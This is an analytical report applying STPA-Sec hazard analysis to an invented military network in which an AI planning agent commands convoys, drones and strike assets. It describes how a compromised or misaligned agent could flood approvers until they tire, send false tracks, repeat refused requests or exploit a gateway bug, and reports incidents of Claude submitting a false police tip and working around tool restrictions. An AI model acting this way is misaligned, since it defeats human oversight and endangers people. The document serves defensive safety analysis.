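Automatic checks take almost no time. In *Bounded Agents*, 99% of authorisation decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an idle machine. But with the checks in place, the agent completed fewer tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Checks can also raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which checks before each action did so by stopping the agent from silently corrupting records it would need later.

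People are much slower. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an office agent. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with a display that showed what the action would lead to.

A half-minute delay matters little if only one convoy changes route in an afternoon. If shelling destroys a bridge and all ten convoys need new routes, however, one officer confirming them in turn at 33.2 seconds each would keep the last convoy waiting about five and a half minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, it would travel another 3.7 kilometres in that time, possibly towards the enemy. The limit therefore protects against one hazard but makes another more likely, because failing to reroute a convoy in time was also one of the agent's unsafe actions.

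The staff could approve alternative routes in advance and let the agent switch between them without asking. This would remove most of the delay, but the enemy might hold one of the approved roads. The agent could then give an unsafe command on its own, and the convoys would return to A.

The drone limit is less disruptive. An honest agent that needed to move six drones would have to wait until minute 20 to move the last two. But the staff can redirect drones themselves at any time, so the limit is a nuisance mainly when they are too busy to do so.

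Time pressure is greatest in defence against incoming weapons, where lawmakers and campaigners tend to make exceptions. The bill that Axios describes would exempt missile defence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that people have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Hossain's volunteers typically took more than three times as long with the ordinary prompt, and they often made the wrong decision.

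### When approval becomes routine

Half of the recount depends on a person paying attention. The confirmation rule moves ten convoys from A to P, which is an improvement only if the officer sometimes refuses. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

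Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt. Some of those requests looked harmless on their own. For example, the agent might ask to send a permitted person a permitted file that it had built from data the user had said must not be sent out. Volunteers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests when they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the display used the same facts to state the action's consequence.

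Most of the gain came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that involved a dependency across several steps, both displays did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. An example would be rerouting a convoy towards a place that the agent will later report as an enemy position.

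The volunteers made twelve decisions each, and half of the requests were malicious. Real officers would see many more requests and hardly any bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to those conditions. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

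Anthropic was arguing for making that classifier the default in its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Still, its customers also approve 97% of requests in real use, though most of these are presumably harmless.

The table applies these rates to a case in which a compromised agent makes one harmful request for each of the 18 units in P. The results are not forecasts, since officers trained to approve strikes might do much better than volunteers or paid testers.

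| Conditions | Harmful requests approved | Expected units out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, display of consequences | 24.2% | 4.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 9.9 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 86.4% | 15.6 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | about 95% | 17.1 |

A compromised agent could also repeat a refused request. If an officer approves a harmful request 24.2% of the time and judges each attempt independently, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 1 − 0.758³, or about 56%. Three attempts with the better display would then succeed at least as often as one attempt with the ordinary prompt. The headquarters could prevent this by suspending the agent's right to make requests after a few refusals.

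Worse, the agent could cause the fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent could send forty trivial convoy changes before the one that mattered, or mark that one urgent. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that when a person rubber-stamps such a request, the system's permissions formally authorise the result. The log would show what looked like a normal approval by an officer. Capping requests as well as orders would make it harder to flood reviewers.

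A staff member other than the strike officer should confirm convoy changes. If the strike officer did it, the new limit would add dozens of routine requests to the same queue as the strike nominations, and the officer might become less careful with both. The limit, which is meant to protect convoys, could then give the agent more influence over the aircraft.

People who tire of approval requests also tend to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings silently widen what the system trusts. If an overworked officer chose such a setting for convoy changes, A would return to 22 units, although the diagram would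 still show a confirmation step.

Leveson complains that official risk assessments assume operators will notice a problem and respond correctly, while accident reports often blame operators for failing to do so. Gregorian and Yoo accordingly rank controls built into the design above those that depend on training and procedures. By that ranking, the drone limit is the stronger of the two, because operator fatigue does not weaken it.

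Human approval can still be worthwhile, particularly for strikes, where many people would want a human to decide even if software made fewer mistakes. Anthropic's customers reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people still seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a single step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, deliberately adding friction, training them in what errors to expect and monitoring the quality of their approvals.

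A headquarters could monitor officers the way Anthropic's vendor monitored testers, by occasionally planting a bad request and recording whether the officer refuses it. The vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so an approval never ran anything dangerous. A headquarters would need the same protection before planting a false strike nomination.

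## How such an analysis goes wrong and how to check it

The count of 36 units and every unsafe action in the analysis depend on the table of 11 links being right. An officer from another headquarters may have to decide whether to trust the analysis of the example network. Repeating it would take weeks, and even a close reading would not reveal a controller that the analysts never thought of. The officer can learn more by comparing the analysis with outside evidence, such as a directive, a radio log or a second team's results. Such checks turn up several faults in the example.

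### Missing controllers

Analysts tend to overlook a controller when they work from documents that describe a task without naming who does it. For instance, a directive might require a monthly review of the agent's permissions but name no reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps in what frontier AI companies publish about their governance. They combined safety frameworks, risk reports and enacted laws into one description of a generic company. They then applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that analysts know only from a written concept. Analysts use it to check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

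They labelled each part of the control structure as explicit, implied or absent. Where the documents were silent they recorded a gap and did not guess, except for practices so common that silence meant nothing. Their model had 21 rows and produced about 50 items to query. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the access policy
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter
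- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The documents also authorized one named controller to expand a deployment temporarily before a full audit, but gave nobody matching authority to reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone doing each of these jobs without saying so in public. They therefore compare each requirement with outside evidence and mark it as evidenced, violated or unknown. An officer inside a headquarters can settle many of the unknowns by asking.

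The officer can apply the same two checks to the example network, looking for a named post behind every command and a power to withdraw whatever someone can grant. The decision to accept or refuse an update to the agent falls inside the system boundary, but none of the 11 links includes it. An update could change how the agent behaves everywhere, so whoever approves it should be on the drawing. In link 2, the staff can both grant and withdraw the agent's powers, as the second check requires. But the drawing shows "commander and staff" as a single box, so it doesn't show whether a duty officer could withdraw those powers at night.

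### Authority that exists only in practice

An analyst who works only from directives can miss the ways people get around slow procedures. Suppose convoy crews have learned that a sergeant in the drone section answers the radio faster than the staff, so they call her when they want a drone overhead, and she moves one. No directive gives her this authority, so the analyst would leave her out, even though she and the agent could give the same drone conflicting orders.

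This fault shows up as orders that match no arrow on the drawing. To find it, the officer can trace each of the last 50 drone movements to a controller, using the drones' own records because a compromised agent could falsify its log. The officer should also look for arrows that no recent order has followed. For example, if nobody has halted a convoy from the staff's console for a year, the current shift may not know how.

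Carlucci and colleagues call this the difference between "Work-as-Imagined" and "Work-as-Done". They say their model, which they built from public documents, covers only Work-as-Imagined. Any analysis based only on documents has the same limit.

### Too little feedback for the job

Designers often give much more thought to commands than to reports. Google has applied STPA to its own software since 2021, and Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that teams new to the method often have missing or inadequate feedback in their systems. In one analysis, a diagram with only four boxes showed that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

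*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a paper by Google engineers published in 2024 by the computing association USENIX, describes the harm this can cause. One program at Google reduces the computing quotas of services that don't use all of theirs. In 2021 it received far too low a usage figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut. The program waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could step in, but it notified no one, and the result was a major outage.

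In a US Army evaluation of software tools, *Evaluating Cybersecurity Tools for Use in an Early STPA-Sec Flow*, Newport and Hetherington (2023) modelled a remotely operated combat vehicle with its control unit and radio link. They checked the model for missing feedback by listing each controller's responsibilities and matching every responsibility to the feedback it needed. The model had far too little feedback. Because the vehicle was their own test example, the result is some evidence of how people build models but not of how vehicles in service are designed. Newport and Hetherington think most teams describe the physical parts in great detail, because parts are easy to think about, and neglect who does what and when.

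The table applies their check to one responsibility in the example network, the staff's duty to halt a convoy that is driving into danger.

| What the staff need to know | Where they get it | Independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the convoy is | The convoy's position reports | Yes |
| Where it is heading | The agent's log and plans | No |
| Whether someone has just changed its route | The agent's log | No |
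| What lies ahead | No source; drone images and road reports go to the agent | No |

The links had looked complete because the staff received something back from every convoy. But the staff could track a convoy accurately on the map without knowing that it was driving into an ambush. Sending the drone images to the staff as well would fill the last row. To fill the second and third rows, convoy crews would have to report to the staff whenever they receive a new route.

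### Delegations that have changed since the drawing

When a headquarters acts on the analysis, its drawing of the network can become out of date. Gregorian and Yoo point out that each remedy adds controllers, commands or feedback that also need analysis. The drawing of the example network is already out of date. The headquarters made a staff officer confirm convoy changes and limited how fast the agent can retask drones, but the drawing's 11 links still show the agent rerouting convoys alone. The drawing also omits a new controller, the software that enforces the drone limit. If that software applied the limit to the staff's orders too, officers might be unable to redirect a drone in time, which is hazard H-4.

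Small changes are harder to spot than new rules. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern in which exceptions to permissions pile up, someone removes alarms that never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the work grows. Each step is reasonable but weakens control. Replacing the AI model has a more sudden effect, because the agent changes at once while the monitoring still suits the old one. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from how the parts depend on one another and have not confirmed them in a real company.

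A headquarters can check the drawing by comparing it with current permissions and delegations, counting the exceptions and noting how old they are. It can also decide in advance which events should reopen the analysis, such as a new directive, an update to the agent or a convoy joining from elsewhere. Software might do some of this, but none of the three STPA tools that Newport and Hetherington tested could link an analysis back to the main model of the system, so someone has to remember that a change in one affects the other.

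### Differences between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to reach different results, but they do not measure by how much. When only one team has done the analysis, readers have no other result to compare it with, so a tidy analysis by a weak team may look just like a good one.

The quality of an analysis seems to depend a lot on the experience of the person leading it. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on a project in which experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and four other organisations learned the method and tried it on real systems. They conclude that a team typically needs a qualified facilitator to check the results for gaps, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects, and that success is limited without one. They also found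 that the FAA lacks specific enough criteria for judging an STPA that a manufacturer submits. The reviewing officer probably lacks such criteria too, and should at least ask who led the analysis and what else they have led.

The most direct check is to have a second team analyse the same system without seeing the first team's results. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed, by the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ unsafe actions and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

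N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose two teams analyze the same network separately and find 40 and 30 unsafe control actions, with 24 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's list, so its 30 findings may be about 60% of the total, which would be about 50. Together the teams have found 46, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because this estimate assumes that the teams' findings are independent, and two teams who learned from the same handbook will tend to miss the same difficult cases.

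An easier check is to withhold some known incidents from the analysts. In the FAA project, participants analysed systems that had already passed standard safety assessments, and only afterwards saw the problems that had emerged in service. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that other teams had overlooked. The findings come from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. A headquarters could still do the same with its last few near misses and see whether the finished list covers them.

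### Ranking findings without probabilities

A commander who receives a list of 46 unsafe actions will want to know which to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank theirs, arguing that estimates made without operating data would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident records.

Gregorian and Yoo offer a way to rank anyway. In place of the probability of a problem, they score how well the safeguards control it:

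| Kind of safeguard | Points |
|---|---|
| A design that makes the cause less likely | 3 |
| Detection followed by a response | 2 |
| Training and procedures | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Points for different kinds of safeguards are added together, up to a maximum of 6. A second safeguard of the same kind adds nothing, because the score is meant to reflect quality more than quantity. If the safeguards eliminate the problem altogether, it is no longer scored on this scale. The score goes on one axis of a matrix, with severity on the other.

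The table scores three findings from the example network, with illustrative safeguards. All three could kill friendly troops, so only the score separates them.

| Finding | Safeguards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the only drone off a convoy's road | The drone's software refuses the order (3); an alarm alerts the staff (2) | 5 |
| The agent reroutes a convoy into an ambush | An officer checks each change (2) after training in how to spot a bad route (1) | 3 |
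| The agent reports a friendly convoy as an enemy column | The fires cell has training in when to doubt a track (1) | 1 |

The false track comes first, whereas a ranking by permissions would have put it last.

The scores are crude, however. In Anthropic's test of approvals, the automatic classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, but both would count as detection with a response and get 2 points. An alarm that relied on the agent's own log would also get 2 points, though it would be useless against a compromised agent. To comply with a Defense Department standard, Gregorian and Yoo pair each band of scores with a probability, so a score of 5 is rated "remote". This brings back the guess about probability that they wanted to avoid, and the rating could be wrong because a compromised agent might well try the drone order at the first opportunity.

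Their rule for severity can make a hazard look worse when a safeguard is added. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and the combined figure is the average of what each safeguard would achieve alone, rounded down. In their example of a cliff path, a safety net makes a fall harmless, so the severity is 4. A guard rail makes falls rarer but no less deadly, so the severity stays at 1. The net alone gives 4, but the net and the rail together average 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or "critical". It would be better to judge severity once, with all the safeguards in place.

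Gregorian and Yoo admit that the even steps in their score are a simplification, since nobody knows how much better one kind of safeguard is than another. The score can put findings in a rough order, but a 4 is not twice as safe as a 2. They also want the people who score the safeguards to be different from those who score the severity. In interviews with 23 people who work on defence risk, they heard about briefings prepared to "make the boss happy" and high risks that staff had quietly downgraded.

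### What an analysis costs

The best-documented figures for the effort involved come from Google. In a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work. By 2024, the engineers writing for USENIX put the effort at "engineer-weeks" per analysis and said they had found hundreds of scenarios. Google's staff are enthusiasts for the method, and neither account includes an estimate of how much the same effort would have found in ordinary testing.

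According to Holthaus, a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. The example network has 10, so a few weeks is a reasonable guess for a first pass, although a real headquarters would need more time for interviews and security clearances. The number of boxes also understates the work involved, since Newport and Hetherington counted more than 40 separate steps within the official four.

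They found little software to help with those steps. Their search began with 180 tools, of which 107 were for cybersecurity, mostly for managing patches on existing systems. Only 23 were for designing new systems, and nine of those seemed to work from a model. They spoke to all nine suppliers but could fully evaluate only three tools. Some suppliers lacked the staff, some tools lacked the necessary features, and one open-source tool had a single developer. Only one of the three tools seemed easier to use than a general modelling language. The market may have improved since 2023.

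Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Holthaus reports that a two-day course was too short to teach people how much detail to put in a drawing. About half the people who registered for the first three-day workshop turned up, and most attendees enjoyed it but never analysed their own systems.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could make up for some of this shortage. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software in which language models carry out parts of the analysis. They tested it on real STPA models by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Language models have improved greatly since then, so today's would probably do better. But the reviewing officer's main worry is omissions, because a language model could fill in every cell of a worksheet correctly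 and still leave out the question of who approves the agent's updates.

Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to suggest loss scenarios for each unsafe action and a separate instance to group them. They warn that using the model this way can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage, so they treat the results as candidate scenarios.

A headquarters faces a further risk if the analysis comes from the same underlying model as the planning agent. One flaw or hidden aim could then affect both, and the analysis might be weakest where the agent is most dangerous. The headquarters should use a different model for the analysis, and people should write the parts about the agent themselves. A language model may be most useful as the second team, which few headquarters could otherwise staff. It would get the same documents as the first team but not the first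 team's list, and the officer could then compare the two lists.

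## Comparing the method with a search for vulnerabilities

Suppose the example headquarters asks a security team to scan the 36 terminals through which its units receive orders. The team compares the software on each terminal with lists of published flaws and finds three that an attacker could exploit, two in supply convoys and one at a drone's ground station. Patching removes all three, but in the original design, which has no limits, the planning agent can still command 22 units alone.

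The patches were worth installing because they stop outsiders from using those terminals to send a convoy down the wrong road. They don't restrict the agent, which was already authorized to command all three units, so a terminal that carries out the agent's commands is working correctly.

Conversely, a model of who may command what can miss software bugs that let an agent exceed its authority. Launch orders in the example pass through a gateway, a computer that forwards messages between two parts of the network and should accept launch orders only from the fires cell. Suppose a bug makes the gateway skip that check when a message has an unusual format. The agent could then give orders to the six launchers directly, and the number of units it can command alone would rise from 22 to 28. The control structure would look the same, because it shows the authority that commanders intended and draws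 the whole path from the fires cell to a launcher as one arrow, without the gateway.

An analyst using STPA-Sec might well write a loss scenario in which somebody forges a launch order. But the scenario would be just as reasonable if the gateway were sound, and only testing the gateway can show whether a forged order would get through. The scan also missed the bug, because the gateway is not a unit terminal and nobody asked the team to test it.

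Limits on the agent can make software flaws matter more. Once a staff officer has to confirm every convoy change, the agent can command only the 12 drones on its own. If the flaws in the two convoy terminals let anyone on the network enter a new route, the agent could use them to reroute convoys without the officer's confirmation. The table gives the number of units the agent could command on its own in each case.

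| Unpatched flaws | Original design | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 12 |
| Three unit terminals | 22 | 14 |
| Gateway | 28 | 18 |
| Terminals and gateway | 28 | 20 |

Patching the terminals doesn't reduce what the agent can do in the original design, but once the limits are in place, it puts two convoys out of the agent's reach. A headquarters that has just cut an agent's permissions therefore has more reason to look for bugs than before. Because the network is invented, it can show that both problems are possible but not how common they are.

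### Stronger rivals than a scan

A vulnerability scan alone is a weak baseline for judging STPA, since even a permissions audit would list the 22 units. Many security methods examine much more than bugs. *Cybersecurity Architectural Analysis for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Span, Mailloux and Grimaila, 2018) surveys methods that the US military and its contractors use or could use. In attack path analysis, for instance, the analyst works out where an attacker could get in, examines the flaws along each route, considers what the attacker would gain and recommends fixes. An analyst who followed every route to the launchers would probably test the gateway.

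As written, the Defense Department's compulsory Risk Management Framework is also broader than a scan. Its six steps run from categorising the information a system handles, through choosing and testing safeguards, to monitoring the system in use. But Span and colleagues report that much security work concentrates on the fourth step alone, testing the safeguards against threats and flaws. They also say that people often apply the framework from the bottom up, by checking compliance with a standard list for that type of system. In their judgement, bottom-up methods are fairly systematic but scale poorly and have not produced secure systems. They based this judgement on published material and did not try each method on a case, which they say could take months or years.

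The word "vulnerability" adds to the confusion. In a scan it means a flaw in a component, but in much of the STPA-Sec literature it means a hazard, which is a state of the whole system. For example, Yu et al., in their phone-app study, count strangers being able to control a car's doors as a vulnerability, regardless of the cause. Two teams could therefore each report that they had dealt with every vulnerability and mean different things.

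The other 14 units (8 strike aircraft and 6 launchers) allow a fairer comparison. A team using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats such as spoofing and tampering, would ask whether someone could impersonate the agent or alter a track on its way to the fires cell. Neither question would identify the false track sent by a compromised agent, because the agent is the genuine sender and the track arrives unaltered.

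A thoughtful team might still ask what would happen if the agent itself lied. STPA makes that question harder to skip because the analyst has to write down what the fires cell believes about a target and the source of each belief, and in the example the agent is the only source. The method's advantage over a good security team therefore lies mostly in those 14 units, and it comes from prompting a question that the team could have asked without STPA.

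### A false tip to the police

Real AI systems have misused both working channels and faulty software. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, as assigned. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

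A scan of the site for software flaws would not have helped, because the form exists to accept tips from the public and it accepted one. An analyst using STPA on Anthropic's test would have asked when submitting a form is dangerous. One fairly obvious context is a form on a real website that asks for evidence the model does not have.

The tip did no known harm to the investigation, nobody was steering the model, and a police web form is very different from a command network. But the case shows an agent sending false information through a properly working channel, and the recipient failing to notice for weeks. It also shows the value of a filter at the receiving end, which the fires cell in the example lacks for tracks.

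Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such incidents into four groups, including submitting sensitive forms. In an incident from another group, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This resembles the gateway problem, since a diagram of the model's intended authority would not have shown the server's flaw.

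The other two groups are harder to classify. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. A link shortener that works as intended has no flaw to patch, but a designer who relied on the tool's limits would have been wrong about what the model could do.

Anthropic says that the impact of all these cases was minimal and that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. If an agent does this just to finish its work, a headquarters shouldn't expect a compromised agent to keep to its permissions.

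### Tracing a flaw to a lost mission

Some methods combine the two approaches. In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) use STPA-Sec to find out what matters to a mission, and public databases of flaws to find out how an attacker could disrupt it. They tried this on a small reconnaissance drone with a camera.

The work starts with a structured discussion called the War Room. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) describes one with two commanders, two designers who knew the drone, and an analyst who led the discussion. The commanders said the mission would succeed if they received clear, continuous video of the area, and fail if a real threat there went undetected. Losing the drone mattered little, because it was small and carried nothing sensitive. The team expected an attacker to try to block the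 service, since the enemy would have little time to prepare anything more elaborate.

From this, the analysts wrote the usual STPA-Sec losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. The loss they ranked highest was losing people or equipment because information was wrong or missing. They then built a three-layer model of the mission's requirements, the system's behaviour and its physical parts. Links between the layers record which parts each requirement depends on.

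Next, the analysts match attacks to parts. Each part has descriptors, such as its radio protocol, and the analysts use them to search three public databases. CVE lists flaws in particular products, CWE lists general types of weakness, and CAPEC lists common patterns of attack. If V is the set of all the entries, the search gives each descriptor *d* a subset of them:

evidence(*d*) ⊆ V

Many of these matches are false, so the analysts go through them and keep only the entries that apply to the part in question.

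The surviving entries let them look for attack chains, which run from one part to the next with a known attack at each step. They also look for impact traces, which run upwards from a part to a loss. One trace for the drone's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver was:

flight control system → control action 3.1 → safety constraint 3.1 → hazard H3 → loss L2

Here H3 is the hazard of losing control of the drone in an unacceptable area, such as over enemy territory, and L2 is the loss of sensitive technology or knowledge. An engineer who finds a flaw in the GPS can use such a trace to tell a commander which losses the flaw might lead to.

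The analysis singled out three subsystems. The last column counts the impact traces that Bakirtzis and colleagues list.

| Part | Specific flaws | What an attacker could do | Traces to a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | 2 | Take over the receiver, then the main microcontroller | 2 |
| Radios | 2 | Crash the software with a set of packets, moving from one radio to the next | 10 |
| Camera | 2 | Run code of their own when the camera starts or restarts | 2 |

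The radios account for 10 of the 14 traces because the ground station, the flight controls and the camera's computer all use them. However, the number of traces is a poor measure of danger, because the mission fails without the camera, which has only two traces.

Some of the matches are loose. Both GPS flaws are in the Android operating system and would matter only if someone had configured the drone in a way that exposed it to them. Bakirtzis and colleagues keep them on the list because caution is acceptable in an early analysis. They say the method can greatly reduce the number of parts to inspect, but they did not measure the reduction against another method, and they accept that in the worst case a mission depends on every part. The results also go out of date when the mission changes, because different parts of the same drone could become critical.

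In the example network, Mission Aware would handle the gateway well. It would trace the gateway's bug to a launch order, to weapons aimed at the wrong people (H-1) and to deaths (L-1), so the headquarters would know to fix the gateway before the convoy terminals. It would probably handle the agent less well, because its formal definition allows an impact trace only if some known attack fits a part of the system. An agent that sends a false track over a link with no flaws may match nothing in a database of software flaws, and then no trace would lead from the agent to a loss. The STPA-Sec tables in the same study list sending wrong information as an unsafe control action, so the analysis would still include the problem, but an analyst would have to add false tracks sent by the agent to the list of attacks by hand.

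Carter and colleagues conclude that an owner may ignore a flaw that has no effect on the mission. This saves money, but it is safe only if the model includes every route an attacker could take. For example, an attacker could use a seemingly harmless bug in an office printer to reach the gateway. Analysing attack chains should reveal this route if the model includes the printer.

### Starting from an attacker's goal

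An analyst can also join the approaches by starting from what an attacker wants. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that STPA models everything from the system's point of view and leaves out the attacker's intentions. They add an attack-defence tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it on the branches below. Branches are joined by "and" if the attacker needs all of them or by "or" if one is enough. The analyst attaches defences to the steps they would block.

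The top level of the tree contains intentions, the middle level contains ways to interfere with a control loop, and the bottom level contains flaws in components. The analyst can also profile the attacker's skills and motives to decide which branches to examine first.

Altawairqi and Maarek use the case of a cyberattack on a German steel mill, which the country's information security office reported in December 2014. The attackers got into the mill's network through a phishing email, moved on to the production network and left the operators unable to stop a blast furnace. Altawairqi and Maarek list ten unsafe control actions for four commands, which open and close a water pump and a hot-air valve. Because they already knew how the attack went, the case shows how to use the method but not whether it would have given any warning. They also derive the wrong constraint from their first unsafe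 action. The unsafe action is that the computer fails to open the water valve, but the constraint forbids the computer to open it.

The approach suits the planning agent quite well. Suppose a compromised agent's goal is to make a launcher fire on a friendly convoy. It could send the order itself through the faulty gateway, or it could send a false track that the fires cell believes. In symbols:

G = B or (T and not S)

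G means the agent has a route to its goal. B means the gateway has the bug, and T means the agent supplies the fires cell with tracks. S means the cell fires only if a second source, which bypasses the agent, confirms the target. T is true throughout the example, so G depends on B and S.

| Gateway patched? | Second source required? | Routes open to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Direct order or false track |
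| Yes | No | False track |
| No | Yes | Direct order |
| Yes | Yes | Neither of these |

A security team would recommend the patch, and an STPA analyst would recommend the second source. If the headquarters followed only one of these recommendations, the agent would still have a way to cause the unsafe control action.

Altawairqi and Maarek expect each branch to end in a flaw that the attacker exploits, but the false-track branch may not. An attacker who steers the agent had to get to it somehow, perhaps through a flaw, but no such flaw is needed if the agent's own aims have diverged.

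### What the comparisons have measured

Torkildson and colleagues, who used a model boat to show that STPA-Sec can miss unencrypted links, also tested several other methods on the same boat. They started with STPA-Sec's results and counted how many new threats each method added.

| Method | What the analyst describes | Threats added |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | How data move between parts | 5 |
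| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack tree | Ways to achieve an attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business process model (BPMN) | The steps of an operation | 1 |
| Socio-technical model (STS-ml) | What people and organisations want from each other | 0 |

The attack tree added a way to tamper with the boat's wireless network. The business process model added a malicious operator who installs a keylogger and learns the boat's movements and cargo. The two threats from misuse cases concerned data flow and encryption, so they may overlap with the five from the data-flow diagram.

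These figures are useful to a team that already uses STPA-Sec and wants to know what to add. They don't show that a data-flow diagram is better than STPA-Sec, because nobody started with the diagram and counted the threats STPA-Sec added. The comparison also covered only one team and one boat, so differences of one or two threats could easily come from who drew the diagram.

They also tried doing the security analysis before the safety analysis. This revealed four more places where messages needed encryption, for example between the cameras and the controllers. The drawing now included links such as the 4G connection, which the control structure had left out because they had no direct part in steering. But part of the gain may again have come from analysing the same boat a second time.

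Other comparisons give conclusions without counts. *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) summarises two of them. The first, on autonomous vehicles, compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, a method that looks for harm by describing how people could misuse a system. STPA-Sec was stronger on the social and organisational side, and CHASSIS focused more on what an attacker might do. The second did not include STPA-Sec. It compared CHASSIS with FMVEA, which adds security to an older method of listing how each component can fail. CHASSIS suited early design and relied heavily on experts, while FMVEA suited later stages, when more detail was available.

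None of these comparisons involved an AI agent. A more informative experiment would plant, say, ten software bugs and ten orders that are authorised but dangerous in some context in the same test network. One team would search for vulnerabilities and another would use STPA-Sec, with the same time and documents. Each team would presumably find most of the problems its method is designed to find, so the more useful result would be how many of the other ten it found.

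### Objections to STPA-Sec as a security method

Engineers who applied STPA-Sec to a hybrid car's battery controls in 2016 found several gaps in the method, and Yu et al. report similar ones. The most common complaint is that the method gives analysts too little help in thinking like an attacker. A longer list of prompts, such as "tampered feedback" or deliberate congestion of a feedback path, partly addresses this, but Torkildson and colleagues used such prompts and still missed the unencrypted links.

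Span and colleagues go further and argue that security work should begin with the threat, because it is hard or impossible to defend against an adversary one doesn't understand. This contradicts Young and Leveson, who start from the mission because defenders know it better than they know their enemies. How much defenders can know about an adversary depends on who it is. They mostly have to guess at an outside attacker's abilities, but a headquarters can list nearly everything its own agent can order or report, whoever is controlling it. Knowledge of the threat is more useful for working out how an attacker might reach the agent or how convincingly the agent could lie. Span and colleagues chose STPA-Sec for their next case study, partly because it was relatively simple.

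Yu et al. compare methods that start from the system to defending a castle by strengthening its walls, whoever the enemy is. The comparison fits outside attackers better than a compromised agent, which is already inside the network and giving orders. STPA-Sec handles compromised agents better than the comparison suggests, because its constraints apply to orders given inside the network.

Another objection is that the method ignores the channels that carry commands. Yu et al. give the example of the command "increase the water flow" in a cooling system. STPA-Sec identifies when that command would be dangerous at a functional level, but does not examine the channel that carries it. The gateway in the example network is part of such a channel. An extension called STPA-SafeSec maps the abstract control structure to the physical components beneath it. The gateway would then appear under the arrow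 for launch orders, and a security team would know to test it. This answers the objection well for forged or altered orders, but does less for leaks of data that play no part in control.

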